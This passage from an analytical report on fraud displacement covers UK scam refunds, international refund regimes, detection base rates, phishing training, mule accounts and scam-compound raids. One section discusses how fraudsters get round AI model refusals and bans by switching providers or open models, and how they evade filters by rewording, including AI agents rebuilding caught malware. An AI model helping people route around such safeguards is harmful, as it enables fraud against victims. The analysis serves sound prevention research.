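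That assumption deserves more doubt than it gets. If the share of losses that victims reported within six months had dropped from 80% to 63%, the six-month window would show a 21% fall even if total losses had not changed. The share could drop if fraudsters switched to scams that take longer to discover. Investment scams are the most likely example, and UK Finance's figures for them reached a record in 2025. However, the prospect of a refund should make people report sooner, and the pattern across firms would be hard to explain if later reporting caused the whole fall.

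The evaluators also sorted their own data by claim date to check it against UK Finance's. With investment scams excluded from the comparison, claims were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, close to the 21% rise in UK Finance's figures. So investment scams alone don't explain why one way of counting shows a rise and the other a fall. Romance scams also take a long time to report, and the two comparisons cover different periods. The rise is measured up to late 2025, after scam payments had climbed again, while the fall is an average for the whole first year. The benefit may have been shrinking by the time the data ended.

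Later data should settle whether scams fell after October 2024. If they did, the backlog of older claims will run out and UK Finance's totals for consumers will drop. The regulator's figures, updated in July (PSR, 2026), don't show a drop yet. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began. But these figures exclude payments made before October 2024, so some increase was inevitable as slower claims arrived.

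### Where the money may have gone

Losses to scams in which the victim sent money abroad were steady from 2020 to 2023, when consumers lost about £21 million. Losses then rose to £60 million in 2025, and cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Neither the victim's bank nor the foreign one has to refund these payments, and the rise started in 2024, as British banks were preparing for the refund rule.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Does the refund rule apply? |
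|---|---|---|---|
| Scam payments abroad (consumers) | £21 million | £60 million | No |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million | No |
| Unauthorised card fraud | £551 million | £595 million | No |
| Unauthorised remote banking fraud | £152 million | £104 million | No |

Anywhere from none to a little over half of the £73 million moved abroad (a displacement quotient, in money, of 0 to about −0.5), depending on how much of the £39 million rise in payments abroad the rule caused. The data can't narrow this range. Stronger checks on outgoing payments should also have caught some scams that send money abroad, which would hide part of the displacement.

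The figures for cryptocurrency losses are a rough estimate from 13 firms. The losses had been climbing since the spring of 2023, before the rules were final, and they fell slightly once refunds began. Most firms also included them in the data behind the 21% fall, so that fall already accounts for most of the increase. Total unauthorised fraud barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Scams between accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases to almost 18,000, but most were small.

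Most of the people the evaluators interviewed said fraud was moving rather than simply disappearing. Many of them work for firms that pay the refunds and would like others to share the cost, so their opinion is weaker evidence than the timing of the foreign payments.

Fraudsters also seem to have turned to smaller sums. Payments to scammers had risen again to 44,600 a month by June 2025, above the 2023 peak. After the rule, payments in purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, rose by more than 10%, and payments in advance-fee scams rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, from a low base. Some banks reported that fraudsters now told victims to split a large sum into several small payments that wouldn't trigger an alert. One firm called prevention "almost non-existent" for single low-value payments, because stopping them would annoy too many honest customers. Cheap AI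 conversation should also produce more small scams, so these figures can't separate its effect from the rule's.

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on checks and claims under the rule, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million from the £73 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported and subtracting £39 million for payments abroad gives a range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still concludes that the rule probably paid for itself, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is a fair argument, and if AI was pushing fraud up anyway, the rule didn't cause all of the rise in payments abroad either. The calculation also leaves out victims' distress, which is a large part of the case for preventing scams.

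Nobody in this exercise counted victims outside Britain. A gang that British banks shut out could target Ireland instead, where people also speak English and the law gives victims no similar general right to a refund. The rise in Irish losses in 2025 is consistent with this, but fraud was growing across Europe, and the Irish total includes every kind of fraudulent payment.

### Do refunds make people careless?

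Insurance can make people take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. A buyer who expects the bank to refund them may be less likely to check whether a stranger on Facebook Marketplace really owns the trainers. Several firms told the evaluators they feared this, and the regulator's critics had predicted it.

There is little sign so far that refunds have made customers more careless. The PSR says firms rejected 3% of claims for customer carelessness in the rule's first 18 months, and 2% in the latest quarter. This is weak evidence, because nobody recorded such rejections before the rule and some firms say carelessness is too hard to prove. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was already rising, and it has risen no faster since the rule began.

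A better reason to expect little effect is that few people know about the refunds. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and about half of victims didn't try to get their money back. This could change, since 53% of people who had received a refund were confident they would get one again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

People may also invent scams to claim refunds. Firms suspected this in about 2,600 cases a quarter after the rule, up from 1,500, though the whole increase came from larger firms that had stayed outside the voluntary code. Claims that firms rejected for this reason made up only 0.5% of the total by value. A false claim is hard to prove in five days, so the true share of false claims could be higher.

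Differences in how firms apply the £100 deduction offer a way to test whether refunds make people careless. Firms that had stayed outside the voluntary code applied it in 93% of cases, and former members in 53%. If refunds do make people careless, purchase scams under £100 should have grown more at firms that refund the full amount than at firms that don't. If they grew equally at both, cheaper attempts or weaker bank checks would be the more likely cause.

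### Who else could pay

Different refund rules give different parties a reason to prevent fraud. Suppose a receiving bank could prevent £100 of scams by spending £60 on better checks. The sending and receiving banks together would be £40 better off. But under the British rule the receiving bank bears only half of the loss, so it has no financial reason to spend £60 to save itself £50. The American chip rule avoided this problem because a shop that hadn't upgraded its terminal bore the whole loss. That works when it is easy to see which side failed, but in a scam it usually isn't easy.

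Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses according to who neglected their duties. The bank pays if it neglected any of its specified duties, such as sending alerts about outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties but the phone company neglected its own, such as filtering texts with malicious links, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers only phishing in which the fraudster makes the payment, so it leaves out authorised fraud, where cheap persuasion matters most.

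Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which parliament passed in February 2025, sets duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government planned to apply them first to banks, phone companies and digital platforms. A firm that breaches its duties faces fines of around A$50 million and may have to compensate victims, but refunds are not automatic.

In the European Union, banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, but most victims who are tricked into authorising a payment get nothing. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 and 38% of the losses from card fraud. The card figure ranged from 12% to over 87% between countries, and PwC Legal thinks this may reflect different national readings of "authorisation" and "gross negligence". In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on rules that move partway towards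 Britain's. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank, and an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up will have to reimburse the bank.

| | Who pays when a customer is tricked into paying | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving firms, half each | Payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Singapore | The customer | The framework covers only phishing |
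| Australia (2025 Act) | Any covered firm that broke its duties | No refund if every firm met its duties |
| EU (2025 deal) | The bank, if the fraudster posed as the bank | Most investment, romance and purchase scams |

British banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. *Digital Fraud* (2026), in the trade magazine *International Banker*, similarly argues for sharing responsibility across the digital economy. Banks stand to gain from this, but the figures support their complaint. In Britain, 69% of authorised fraud cases start on online platforms, accounting for 30% of the money lost, while 12% start with calls and texts, accounting for 31%.

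A refund rule that depends on the type of payment gives fraudsters a reason to ask for a different type. A duty on the platform where the scam began applies whether the victim pays by bank transfer, cryptocurrency or a transfer abroad. To avoid it, fraudsters would have to find victims somewhere else, which the Taiwanese advertisements suggest can be easy when the duty applies in only one country.

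## Do AI safeguards, filters and warnings reduce fraud or redirect it?

A bank's fraud check comes late, when the victim already believes the story and wants to pay. Before that, AI companies can make their models refuse to write the fraudster's messages, phone companies can block the messages, and recipients may recognise them as fraud. These measures raise the cost per attempt (c) or lower the conversion rate (q), but fraudsters can evade some much more easily than others.

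| Measure | What it changes | What a fraudster can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies refuse requests and ban accounts | Raises c | Use another company's model, or an open one |
| Software detects scam calls and messages | Lowers q | Reword the message |
| Phone companies check who is sending | Lowers q, raises c | Use a messaging app or a local SIM card |
| Law makes platforms act against scams | Raises c | Move to another platform or country |
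| Banks and employers warn and train people | Lowers q | Tell a better story |
| Bots pose as victims | Raises the cost of people who never pay | Automate the conversation |

### Refusals and bans

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a scam network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, from ChatGPT. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) lists investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams, all running at once. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent personas, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Based on the scammers' own messages, OpenAI thinks they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it doesn't know how much the victims lost.

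Anthropic has closed similar operations. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a network of fake dating apps and a shop that sold stolen card records with a map of the cardholders' addresses. Anthropic (2025) listed a romance-scam bot and services that produced synthetic identities. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam in Eastern Europe whose operators used Claude to make their clumsy English read like a native speaker's.

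Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical. A list of bans also can't show how many fraudsters a company missed or how many came back. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. But someone who checks a suspicious text protects one person, while the Poipet network may have targeted hundreds, so the number of uses is a poor measure of harm.

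A ban hurts a fraudster more the sooner it comes. In the $70 furniture scam, a conversation costs 2 cents and the fraudster keeps $35 per victim, so he breaks even if one conversation in 1,750 ends in payment. Suppose a ban costs him $200 in lost accounts and time. If it comes after 10,000 conversations, it adds 2 cents to the cost of each, and he needs one in 875 to end in payment. If it comes after 100 conversations, it adds $2 to the cost of each, and he needs one in 17, which would probably end the scam. A romance scam that takes thousands of dollars from each victim could survive either ban.

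Fraudsters can also change models. If each model i costs pᵢ per conversation and its safeguards add fᵢ in extra trouble, a fraudster who knows all the options pays

c = the smallest of (p₁ + f₁), (p₂ + f₂), …

A company that strengthens its safeguards therefore raises c only as far as the next cheapest option. Suppose one commercial model costs 1 cent per conversation, another costs 2 cents, and an open model on rented computers costs 5 cents. If the cheapest company refuses fraudulent requests, c rises to 2 cents. If every commercial company refuses them, c rises to 5 cents. With an expected penalty of 10 cents per attempt, the increase from 1 to 5 cents raises the break-even rate from 0.31% to 0.43%. In the saturation model with b at 0.8, it reduces the number of victims by about 7%.

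In Squire's test, some models nearly always refused to take part and others nearly always agreed. Fraudsters seem to know they have this choice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the people it banned increasingly seemed to use several models. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a case unrelated to fraud, in which people linked to Chinese law enforcement continued a covert campaign with other tools after a model refused to help.

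The main reply is that many would-be fraudsters don't know their options. For a beginner who can't run an open model, f is large everywhere, and one refusal may be enough to stop them. This is consistent with the beginners on cybercrime forums who got little out of AI. Safeguards probably do keep some beginners out, but in a crowded market newcomers mostly take victims from other fraudsters, so keeping them out saves fewer people than they would have defrauded.

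Bans also produce evidence, which may be more useful than the friction they create. OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet network began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI then passed signs of the network's activity to other companies and the authorities. Sharing this information can get a gang's phone lines cut off and raise its expected penalty (R). A fraudster who moves to a privately run model leaves no such evidence, so a company that refuses a suspicious user without investigating may lose the chance to find the rest of the gang.

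### Why most alarms are false

Software can also look for scams in calls and messages. The difficulty is that nearly all calls are honest. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 99% of the fraudulent calls but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 calls it would do this:

| | Fraudulent calls | Honest calls |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 999 |

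Of the detector's 1,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or 9%. Catching every fraudulent call would barely raise that share. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one honest call in 1,000.

Whether being right 9% of the time is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Cutting off ten honest calls to stop one fraudulent call would be intolerable. A warning is a smaller nuisance, but it also prevents less fraud than it seems to, because most people wouldn't have paid anyway. If one target in 500 pays and the average loss is £2,300, an alarm that is right 9% of the time prevents at most 41p of losses per alarm on average. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if the person who sees it values the lost time and worry at less than 41p. People who have had ten false alarms may also not read the next one.

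Detecting AI-made speech is a different task from detecting fraud. Suppose 5,000 honest calls come from AI assistants that confirm appointments, and 50 of 100 fraudulent calls use a cloned voice. A perfect detector of artificial speech would flag 5,050 calls, of which about 1% would be fraudulent, and miss the 50 fraudulent calls made in a real voice. The share of flagged calls that are fraudulent would fall as more honest businesses used AI. The detector is more useful when an artificial voice has no innocent explanation, as when a caller who sounds like the finance director asks for an urgent transfer.

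Combining checks can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a second detector, as accurate as the first, checks the 1,098 flagged calls. It would flag 98 of the 99 fraudulent ones and about 10 of the 999 honest ones, so 91% of its alarms would be right. This result holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and both may well flag an honest but unusual call.

Ma and colleagues built a detector for the second stage, when a bank has already found a payment suspicious and phones the customer. Scams are therefore common among these calls. The detector uses the customer's answers to identify the kind of scam under way, which could help the bank's employee explain what will happen next. In tests on 1,115 real conversations, it picked the correct one of six broad scam categories 84% of the time. It was also far better at identifying the specific type than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model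 that was given a few examples. These scores measure how well it distinguishes between scams, and they are a poor guide to how often it would alarm an honest customer. Two of the researchers work for the company Charm Security, which has an interest in the result.

Other software helps the person receiving the messages. Tan, See and Kok (2025) trained a model to imitate scammers in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*. As the user chats with a stranger, the model predicts what a scammer would write next. If the stranger's reply is very similar, the user has reason for suspicion, and if the prediction looks absurd beside it, the stranger is probably honest. In experiments, people recognised scams better with this help, especially job scams, but the people most at risk were often the least willing to accept it.

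Fraudsters can respond to a filter by rewording their messages, and AI makes rewording nearly free. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, Russian spies used AI agents to rebuild their malicious software whenever a security product caught it. Anthropic fears that attackers will learn to evade filters faster than defenders can update them. General-purpose language models seem to recognise unfamiliar scams better than classifiers trained on old ones, so rewording may be less effective against them. A filter should last longer still if it depends on something that costs money to replace, such as the sender's registered name or phone number.

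### Singapore closes a channel

Fraudsters in Singapore used to send texts that showed the name of a trusted organisation instead of a phone number. Since 31 January 2023, any organisation that sends texts under a name has had to register it, and phones show unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". Under an earlier scheme, people received the fakes until the name's real owner confirmed they were fake. The new registry can block them before delivery, according to MCI, the communications ministry. It checks the sender and ignores the content, so it doesn't depend on whether a message sounds fraudulent.

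Scams by text fell 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory, according to Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA. Phone companies had also begun to block calls from abroad that falsely showed a Singaporean number. International calls with Singapore's +65 prefix fell from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023, 12 million of which the companies blocked as fakes.

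Total fraud kept rising, however. Scam cases rose 47% in 2023, after rising 33% in 2022. If they had continued to grow by 33%, there would have been about 4,500 fewer cases in 2023 than there were. That is what one would expect if fraudsters had simply moved from texts to other channels, although cases could have accelerated for other reasons. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* and its *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* show how fraudsters reached their victims afterwards:

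| First contact | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 12,368 | 15,145 | 9,355 |
| Social media | 13,725 | 14,991 | 10,448 |
| Phone calls | 7,196 | 6,739 | 5,477 |
| Online shopping platforms | 4,893 | 5,079 | 3,804 |
| All scams | 46,563 | 51,501 | 37,308 |

Cases that began on messaging apps rose by more than a fifth in 2024, and those on Telegram almost doubled. By 2025 only 450 cases began with a text. Some fraudsters moved the same story to another channel. In 2026 people were still getting messages about undeliverable parcels through Apple's iMessage, which the registry doesn't cover.

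Once callers could no longer fake local numbers, they obtained real ones through shell companies and people who lent their names. The police shut down 57,700 mobile lines linked to scams in 2024 and more than 105,000 in 2025. A real SIM card costs more than a fake number and links the fraud to someone in Singapore, so the controls raised c and R even though the calls continued.

The trend reversed in 2025, when cases fell by 28% and losses by 18%, to S$913 million. In June 2024 the government had required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the Carousell marketplace to put systems in place to disrupt scams. Cases involving these companies fell by 36.5% in 2025, which the police take as a sign that the rules worked. Phone scams, which the rules didn't cover, also fell by 19%, so something else must explain part of the decline. The fall in phone scams also suggests that the rules didn't mainly push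 fraudsters from the big platforms to the phone.

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that cases fell a further 14% and losses a further 18% in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Phone scams fell by almost half. By then more than a million subscribers had chosen to block all calls from abroad, and since February nobody had been able to register more than ten monthly-contract SIM cards.

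Fraud cases on Carousell rose by 17%, largely because of a craze for Pokémon cards, which sellers offered for pre-order months before delivery. Losses to business email compromise rose from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. Even if gangs shut out by the other controls had caused that whole increase in losses, it would offset only 30% of the fall in losses to other scams (a displacement quotient, in money, of −0.3).

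Judging by these figures, closing one channel moved fraud elsewhere, while closing several reduced it, at least within Singapore. The figures don't show how many gangs turned to other countries. Singapore had 14,000 fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and that many extra cases spread across the rest of the world would be too few to notice. The government has still kept tightening its rules. In August 2026 it issued stricter ones for messaging, social media and shopping services, and it has proposed fines of up to S$10 million for companies that break them.

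Something similar happened in the Philippines, where the caller-identification app Whoscall recorded 87% fewer scam texts in 2025, according to GMA News. Whoscall thought scammers had shifted to phone calls, but it also recorded 22% fewer scam calls. Late in the year, scam texts rose again as fraudsters used devices that send messages directly to nearby phones, bypassing the phone company. This requires someone to be near the victims, which should make it much riskier than texting from abroad.

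### Warnings and training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this kind of training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital sent everyone a fake email about once a month for eight months in 2023. Four randomly chosen groups got different versions of the lesson when they clicked, while a fifth, the control group, saw an ordinary error page.

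On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered much more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy. People who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course also showed no sign of clicking less.

The lessons reached few people, because a typical email caught only about 10% of the staff. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Staff who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Those who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because staff who finished a plain page of advice did no better than those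 who closed it.

Training of this kind is a small inconvenience to fraudsters. It cut the odds of a click by 9.5%, which they could offset by sending about 10% more emails. At four cents for a tailored email, that costs almost nothing. The difference between the password and holiday emails suggests that a better story would increase clicks far more.

Training did even worse in an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another company. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that the lessons didn't help and could make people more likely to click, but that warnings attached to suspicious emails did work. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slight benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues note that emails threatening consequences for future mistakes worked just as well. The benefit seems to come from reminding people that phishing exists. The follow-up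 also found that training could make employees overconfident.

The 2021 experiment found that having staff report suspicious emails was more promising. If one person reports a message, the company can remove it from everyone's inbox, so alert employees protect careless ones. AI may weaken this defence because tailored emails differ from one another and because people in Francia's study were less likely to report the more personal ones.

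Singapore piloted training by phone from March to August 2026. Automated callers posed as government officials and used scripts close to those of real scammers. About 5,000 people took part, which is too few to show an effect on actual fraud. Singapore has about six million people and had 1,363 cases of this scam in half a year, so one would expect about one case among 5,000 people in the same period.

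Warnings about a particular payment are better timed, because they arrive when fraud is likely. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) describes more than 32,800 texts that the police and banks sent to 26,000 people who seemed to be in the middle of a scam. The police credit this work with preventing at least S$267.5 million in losses, or about S$10,000 per person. That estimate is hard to check because nobody can observe what people would have lost without the warning. The average per person is also six times the median loss in reported cases, although a few very large savings could account for the difference.

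Some victims need more than a text message. Banks referred 1,266 customers to the police, who intervened directly and estimate that they saved about S$57,000 per customer. A new law also let the police restrict the bank accounts of people who refused to believe they were being deceived, and they did so 12 times in the first seven months.

None of these figures comes from comparing people who got a warning with similar people who didn't. A bank could get better evidence without leaving anyone unprotected by randomly assigning customers differently worded warnings and comparing how many in each group lost money.

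### If some people become harder to fool

Warnings might protect alert people only by sending fraudsters to everyone else. The saturation model suggests this happens under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose half the population becomes impossible to deceive, and b is 0.8 for the rest.

| What fraudsters do | Attempts on each person still at risk | Victims among those people | Victims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
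| Can't tell who is alert, and cut back until attempts pay again | −58% | −16% | −58% |
| Avoid alert people at no cost, and adjust their numbers freely | No change | No change | −50% |
| Avoid alert people, but make as many attempts as before | +100% | +15% | −43% |

Suppose warnings teach half of potential victims to recognize a scam. If fraudsters can't tell who is alert, they waste half their attempts. Some give up, and even the people who learned nothing become safer. If fraudsters can tell, they stop targeting the alert half, but the other half is no more profitable than before, so they have no reason to make more attempts there. Attempts shift onto the people still at risk only if the total number of attempts is fixed. A scam compound with fixed costs to cover might keep that number steady for a while.

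A chatbot can find out in a few messages who is wary, which removes the extra protection that wary people give everyone else. But a fraudster who pays for software by the conversation can cut back immediately, so attempts should concentrate on vulnerable people less often.

The bigger problem is the model's assumption that the half of the population made alert by warnings is representative. If the people most at risk ignore help, as Tan and colleagues found, the newly alert half may include few future victims. If that half would have suffered only a tenth of the losses, protecting everyone in it would cut total losses by about a tenth.

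### Wasting the fraudster's time

In the screening model, a bot that poses as a victim raises C, the cost of working on someone who won't pay, and lowers d, the share of people who would. Such bots are cost-effective against human scammers. If a bot uses 2 cents of computing to waste an hour of work that costs the gang $4, the gang loses $200 for every dollar the defender spends.

Decoys would hurt an automated scam gang much less. The gang and the defender would pay about the same for computing, so the defender would spend about a dollar for every dollar it cost the gang. The gang could also tolerate far more decoys before it lost money.

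Decoys still hurt where the gang depends on something scarce. In a romance scam, for example, a bot that reaches the senior specialist wastes expensive time. Accounts and phone lines are scarce too. In the earlier example of the $5 marketplace account, each decoy costs the gang 10 cents in account use and 2 cents in computing.

A decoy can also ask where to send the money. In a trial in Singapore, the police gave banks the numbers of accounts linked to scams, and for each one the banks found and stopped at least one more that nobody had reported. At that rate, a gang could lose two accounts each time a bot gets a new account number from one of its scammers, however little the gang spends on conversations.

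## What happens when the scammers' money and workforce are targeted?

A fraudster can reword a blocked message in seconds, but still needs somewhere to receive the money and, in longer scams, people to do part of the talking. As chat gets cheaper, these two needs limit a gang's growth, and banks and police can try to make both harder to meet.

Cutting the supply of a scarce resource that scammers need reduces fraud more than raising its price. Suppose a crackdown on launderers pushes their fee in the $70 furniture scam from half of each payment to three-quarters. The fraudster then keeps $17.50 instead of $35, so the break-even rate doubles from one payer in 1,750 to one in 875. In the saturation model with b at 0.8, this reduces the number of victims by only about 16%. But if gangs were already using every account they could get, and banks permanently closed half of them, the scam could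 collect at most half as many payments, however cheap the chat became.

### The banks behind the spam

The classic evidence for attacking a bottleneck comes from spam, where sending messages was nearly free long before AI. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied online shops that sold medicines and counterfeit software through spam. In a 2011 study, members of the team had bought goods from such shops, traced the payments, and found that three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95% of the spam.

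A shop needs a merchant account to take card payments, and few banks would open one for such a risky business. Setting up a new account could take weeks, whereas a shop that lost its web address could replace it in minutes for a few dollars. The bank also typically held back a tenth of the shop's takings for three to six months to cover disputes. A shop that lost its account probably lost that money too, often more than $1 million.

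By late 2011, companies whose products the shops copied were using this weakness. They placed test orders, and the card network identified the bank that had taken the payment and threatened it with fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 of the programs that ran these shops, completed 429 orders over two years, and learned which accounts had drawn complaints. They then looked at what each program did after an account went out of use:

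| After a merchant account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The program used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The program used an account at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| The researchers could not buy from it again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove the programs out of their banks, but most found another. The difference between 21% and 18% is too small to mean much, since 21% is only ten accounts.

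The results differed greatly between the two trades. The researchers could not buy again after six of 16 complaints about software, but after only four of 32 about medicines. One software maker had complained about every program it could find, and complained again whenever a program opened a new account, so no bank had a reason to take on such a client. A user of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programs had closed. Complaints about the pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were also bigger and more profitable.

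The surviving shops found ways round the complaints, but some of these drove customers away. Two programs that sold software kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that complained. Pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and the share of payments they mislabelled rose from about 10% to nearly 70%. Some demanded photo ID to keep out test buyers, and a marketer for one of them complained that only about 10% of orders now went through.

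Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, tested undermining the payment system of booters, which are attack-for-hire websites. This limited what the booters could do and made accepting payments riskier for them.

### What cryptocurrency changed

The card networks had power over the spammers because nearly all customers paid by card. Some shops that lost their accounts tried Bitcoin, but it failed because customers who wanted cheap tablets had no reason to learn a new way to pay when another shop would take their card.

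A scammer can make the new payment method part of the story. Someone who believes in a cryptocurrency investment expects to buy cryptocurrency and follows instructions on how to do it. Extortionists can also demand the new method, because their victims can't choose another seller. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) examines sextortion emails, which threaten to release sexual material unless the reader pays in Bitcoin. Earlier spammers had to keep up believable websites and find a bank that would take their payments, but an extortionist needs only a Bitcoin address, which is free and doesn't require a bank's approval.

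Cryptocurrency weakened the old bottleneck without removing it. Most victims still have to buy the cryptocurrency, usually from an exchange, and launderers have to turn it back into ordinary money. Exchanges can check identities and refuse customers at both points. But no equivalent of Visa can fine a careless exchange in another country, and the British refund rule doesn't cover payments to exchanges.

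### Mule accounts and the weakest firm

Scams that use bank transfers need mule accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) argues that fraudsters can create fake accounts and messages at will but not places to cash out, so many attacks send their money through a few points. Those points are a better target for detection than the messages.

In Britain, scam money went disproportionately to accounts at smaller firms. The PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), which covers payments made before the refund rule began on 7 October 2024, reports that smaller firms received scam money at 41 times the rate of the 14 largest banking groups, measured by value. But the same data also show that the smaller firms received 34% of the scam money and 19% of all consumer payments, which implies a rate only about 2.2 times that of the big banks.

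The regulator doesn't explain the difference, but it probably comes from averaging. For 2023, PSR (2024) divided the average rate of the smaller firms by the average rate of the large ones and got 18. This kind of average gives a tiny firm as much weight as Barclays. At Guavapay, a small firm that regulators have since barred from taking new customers, nearly 11% of incoming transactions were fraudulent. The data also leave out smaller firms that received no scam money from the big banks' customers, which raises the average.

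These figures show that fraudsters heavily favour some firms, since the three smaller firms with the highest rates received 15% of the scam money and 3% of the payments. It is harder to establish that the money moves to the weakest institution. In 2022 the payment firm Clear Junction received £10,355 of scam money per £1 million of payments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Regulator Reveals Large Disparity in APP Fraud Reimbursement*. In the 2024 data it was no longer among the 20 highest firms by value, and the highest, Prepay Technologies, received £3,132 per £1 million. This is consistent with fraudsters leaving a firm as it tightened its checks and going to the next weakest, but a small firm's rate can also swing widely when it gains or loses a few business clients.

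Shutting the three worst firms would have left 85% of the scam money at other firms, and some of the remaining 15% would have moved to them. A rule that makes every receiving firm pay does more, because the next weakest firm faces the same cost. The sharp falls at the worst British firms after the refund rule are consistent with this.

### Slowing the payment down

A mule can pass money on within minutes, so it matters whether a bank acts before or after the payment arrives. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. When the simulated banks let every payment through and traced the money afterwards, victims permanently lost 61% to 72% of the stolen value, depending on how far the trace reached and how many accounts the money passed through. When the banks blocked suspicious payments before they settled, the loss was 8% to 10%, and better tracing hardly changed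 it. The model's assumptions about tracing have not yet been checked against real data.

Blocking or holding payments also inconveniences honest customers. Suppose a bank holds transfers above £5,000 to new recipients for one day, one in every 1,000 of these transfers is a £12,000 scam, and a quarter of victims realise within the day. The hold then saves £3,000 per 1,000 transfers, or £3 each, so it is worth having if the delay costs the average customer less than £3. For £100 transfers, with the same scam rate and the same share of victims realising in time, it would save 2.5p each.

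Most people wouldn't pay £3 to avoid waiting a day, but someone who misses the deadline for buying a house could lose far more. If one customer in 100 loses £300 because of the delay, the average cost reaches £3 and cancels the gain. A bank can avoid much of this loss by letting customers tell it about a large payment in advance.

Real holds are usually narrower than this. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In October 2025, Singapore's main banks began holding or rejecting transfers that would take more than half the money out of a large account within a day. Losses in Singapore then fell, but many other controls arrived around the same time, so nobody can say how much the holds contributed.

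A payment hold works best against scams that depend on panic, such as a call from a fake police officer, because it gives the victim time to calm down or ask someone. It does little against a romance scam that has gone on for three months, because the victim will still trust the scammer the next day. Fraudsters can also spread the payment over several days, as some already do in Britain.

### Raids in Myanmar and Cambodia

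Authorities can also target the workers who talk to victims. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several areas just across its border with Myanmar, and the militias that control those areas released about 7,000 people from scam compounds. In October Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and found more than 2,000 people inside. SpaceX then disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite terminals near suspected scam sites.

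Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025. The following April, Amnesty International counted 86 compounds in operation, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reports that the government had intervened at only 24 of them. The higher count doesn't necessarily mean the industry grew, because Amnesty also saw signs that compounds were splitting into smaller sites, some in residential areas. In August 2026 the government announced that no compounds remained.

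The United States used sanctions, which bar Americans from doing business with listed people and companies and freeze their US assets. In September 2025 the US Treasury listed targets in Cambodia and Myanmar and said scam operators there had stolen about $10 billion from Americans in a year, according to APSN (2025), a regional news site. Sanctions mainly target cash-out. Banks and exchanges that want to keep their American business have to drop the listed companies, so moving the money costs more and k falls.

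### Where the operations went

The raids displaced scam operations but did not dismantle them, according to a study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) that McPherson reported for Reuters in July 2026. Gangs were moving from Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa, choosing places with weak regulation. UNICRI (2026), a UN institute, also lists the displacement of scam operations across and beyond Southeast Asia among the main trends of early 2026.

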